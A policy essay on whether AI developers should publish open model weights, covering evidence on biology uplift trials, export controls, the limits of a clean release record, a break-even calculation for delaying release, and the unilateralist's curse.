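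Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something new, a remedy exists, and they can spread it easily. Software flaws often meet all three conditions, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, but the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. There is hardly any remedy for published uranium enrichment methods, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

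After OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its language model GPT-2, critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often gets it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which are on average harder to fix than software, although they expected some remedy to exist in many cases. Criminals had already used a fake voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Software that detects AI output may not solve the problem either, because attackers can use it to discard whatever it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

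By 2026 the best-documented danger from open models was hacking, where defenders can patch flaws, so pessimism about releasing weights is less convincing for the models that now cause the most concern. However, publishing a single flaw gives defenders one thing to fix, while publishing a model gives attackers a tool for finding flaws in any system they can reach. Many organisations are also slow to fix even known flaws, as the South Korean banks showed.

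Defenders can use hosted models without having the weights, so publishing them most helps defenders that a host would refuse or overlook, such as Hugging Face. It also helps attackers that a host would have blocked. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends largely on how well hosts can tell them apart.

### Does a model supply the missing skill?

Published papers did not enable beginners to make viruses or atomic bombs, partly because the readers lacked practical skill. A language model can answer questions, examine photographs of an experiment and suggest what went wrong, so it might supply some of that skill.

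*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

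| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no clear difference to the main result. The gap between the groups in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 stages. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

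This is evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and there appears to be no comparable laboratory trial with such experts. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

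Models help much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These scores made the weak laboratory results surprising.

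Practical skill may explain only part of the difference. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, not on a trial. If they are right, better advice could make a large difference, but nobody has yet repeated the trial with newer models.

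Developers who release an open model therefore can't rely on the protection that the flu papers had, because some of the missing skill may now come with the download, and more may come with the next model. But a model can't supply DNA that a company refuses to make, or the plutonium that India got from its reactor. Better advice still matters least for nuclear weapons. Hacking may not require any hard-to-get material, because a model can write the attack and carry it out on a rented computer.

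### Computing power and export controls

After publishing reactor science, governments could still limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they controlled reactors and fuel. For AI, they might try to control the models or the processors that run them.

According to Sherman (2026), *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, export controls have worked much less well on digital goods than on physical ones. American export rules include a licensing category for model weights, but Tech Policy Press reported in July 2026 that the government was not enforcing it. Open models had avoided the restriction anyway, because nobody can contain a file that people around the world have already copied.

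Hosted models are easier to control, but an attempt to do so in June 2026 showed how clumsy this can be. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay.

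The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. Landsat's advisers made much the same argument against bringing back fees.

Processors are physical and few companies make the best ones, so they look more like reactors. But foreign companies can use restricted processors over the internet without importing them, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would close this gap. Even then, Wessner expects semiconductor controls to delay China's progress without securing a lasting American lead (*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, 2026).

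A delay can still help by giving defenders more time to prepare. But training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so limits on processors could slow the development of new frontier models without stopping people from using existing ones.

Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of processors, as DNA suppliers check their customers, but they would find it harder to check what those customers are doing. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, while a cloud company would have to examine a customer's private computations to distinguish an attack from a security test. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than either, because reactor fuel has few uses and they can count it.

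Download sites are another possible control point. An August article in Tech Policy Press argued for banning open models that fail a safety review, but acknowledged the objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The withdrawn datasets suggest that a ban would also deter some casual users and companies with something to lose, but not determined attackers.

### What a clean record can prove

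Most of the eight releases have no documented record of severe misuse. Suppose, generously, that none of them caused any severe harm, and that all carried the same risk as publishing a frontier model. If each release had a chance p of causing severe harm, the chance of eight harmless releases in a row would be (1 − p)⁸. The highest value of p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a run is

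p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

Eight harmless releases can't rule out a risk as high as 31%, which is the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval. The actual risk may be lower, but few people would publish a model if they thought it had a 31% chance of causing a disaster.

The assumptions also make the record look more informative than it is. If investigators would have noticed only half of severe harms, the limit would rise to 62%. India's nuclear test is a possible counterexample, although it relied on much more than published science. Counting it as one severe harm in eight cases would raise the limit to 47%.

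More importantly, these eight cases are famous releases, not a random sample. They come from different fields and clearly carried different risks. We can learn almost nothing from satellite images of forests, for example, about the danger of a model that can break into banks.

AI developers have published thousands of models, but most could not build a complete cyberattack, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about a model that can. A thousand harmless releases would lower the upper limit on the risk of harm per release to 0.3% only if the next model were no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

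It is also hard to know whether a release was harmless. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found and blocked five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). If those scientists had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would have had no way to notice. We therefore can't infer from past releases that publishing the next frontier model is safe, and have to rely mostly on tests of that model.

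### The value of waiting

A developer that holds back its weights can still offer the model as a hosted service, so waiting loses only the extra value that open weights would have added. Suppose that this value is an illustrative $100 million a month, and that a rival will publish an equally capable model in 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's estimate for hacking.

cost of waiting = $100 million × 5.5 = $550 million

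Now suppose the danger is a single disaster that would cost $100 billion. Release and waiting come out equal when

chance of harm that waiting would prevent = $550 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.55%

If waiting would prevent more risk than this, the developer should wait. A benefit of $100 million a month would be about right if people got $1 billion a month of value from the model and openness accounted for a tenth of it, which is within the rough range for Landsat. But nobody has measured this for any AI model, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

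| Added benefit per month | Months until a rival publishes | Cost of the disaster | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4 | $100 billion | 0.4% |
| $100 million | 5.5 | $100 billion | 0.55% |
| $100 million | 7 | $100 billion | 0.7% |
| $10 million | 5.5 | $100 billion | 0.055% |
| $1 billion | 5.5 | $100 billion | 5.5% |
| $100 million | 5.5 | $10 billion | 5.5% |
| $100 million | 5.5 | $1 trillion | 0.055% |

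The lag is the only one of these numbers that anyone has measured, and it affects the answer least. Plausible disagreements about the benefit or the size of the disaster can change the answer a hundredfold. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for making the decision.

The break-even figure also applies only to harm that delaying the release would prevent. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of leading to the disaster, but in three cases out of four the attacker would otherwise wait and use the rival's model. Delaying the release then lowers the risk by only 0.5 percentage points, and releasing now is slightly better.

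Delaying a release prevents more harm if defenders use the time well. In 5.5 months, software companies can fix many of the flaws that a new model finds, so a delay could prevent some attacks permanently. Developing a new vaccine or setting up a national system for screening DNA orders would usually take longer. A short delay might therefore do little more than postpone biological misuse, unless the developer waits until a particular defence is ready, as the US biosecurity board suggested for dangerous flu research.

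A serious objection to the calculation is that it treats the lag as fixed, when each release may shorten it. Rivals can build on published weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's model, so today's release may make the next dangerous model arrive sooner. Suppose defenders therefore lose a month of preparation that would have reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That adds $100 million to the release's expected cost and lowers the break-even chance from 0.55% to 0.45%. The break-even chance would fall further if the release shortened the preparation time for several later models.

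Keeping weights private wouldn't keep the lag constant either. Rivals can train on a hosted model's answers or learn from a published description, as they did with AlphaFold 3. The size of the effect is unknown, but because of it, a developer who counts only the immediate consequences will probably publish too readily.

Shevlane and Dafoe object more fundamentally to relying on what rivals will do. If every developer publishes because another is about to, each decision looks harmless, but together they make the danger certain. They suggest asking what decision the whole field should adopt. This is a better question for a government or an industry agreement. A single developer can't make its rivals follow the answer, and if they will publish anyway, its own restraint achieves less.

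### When any one developer can publish

Even developers who care only about the common good would publish too often if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take an action, whether it happens depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

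Suppose publishing a particular model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates the value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release is beneficial. With N developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

In the model, the chance that at least one developer publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is reckless or greedy. Adding developers can only raise this chance, because a cautious developer can't cancel out an optimistic one who has already published.

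Real developers are less independent than the model assumes, since they use similar tests and read one another's research. If this makes their errors similar, the effect is smaller. But the model also leaves out their commercial reasons for publishing or withholding weights. DeepSeek's risk policy may add to the problem, because another company's mistaken release would make it easier for DeepSeek to publish.

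Developers could allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a margin of safety before they release weights. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent acting alongside one other should go ahead only if it estimates the value of the action to be at least 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A developer that is more optimistic than every rival therefore has reason to doubt its assessment. Developers could also share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. In 1974, American biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments until a conference could agree on safety rules the following year.

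One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. For example, a small group posted the coronavirus genome openly before anyone else, and vaccine designers started work within a day. A rule that required wide agreement might have delayed that work. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also accept that other pressures can make a group too cautious, in which case some unilateral action helps. The genome was a good candidate for unilateral release because the virus was already spreading and publication added little risk.

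The reverse problem can arise when everyone has to cooperate and a single refusal spoils the result. A complete human genome needed sequence from many laboratories, and each could have hoarded its part. If ten laboratories had each held a tenth of the genome, and each had a 90% chance of releasing its share, the whole sequence would have had only a 35% chance of being released. Each laboratory also had a selfish reason to hoard, since it could use everyone else's data while withholding its own.

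The Human Genome Project avoided this because its two main funders made rapid release a condition of their grants, so laboratories no longer had to trust one another to share.

No pair of funders has comparable influence over frontier AI. Governments that subsidise computing power could require developers to publish weights or to delay publishing them. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country follows only its own law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the most permissive country decides the outcome. The genome project's leaders persuaded Germany and Japan to make exceptions to their own rules partly because both wanted a place in the project. A country that asks its developers to hold back a model would need a similar reason to expect the others to do the same.
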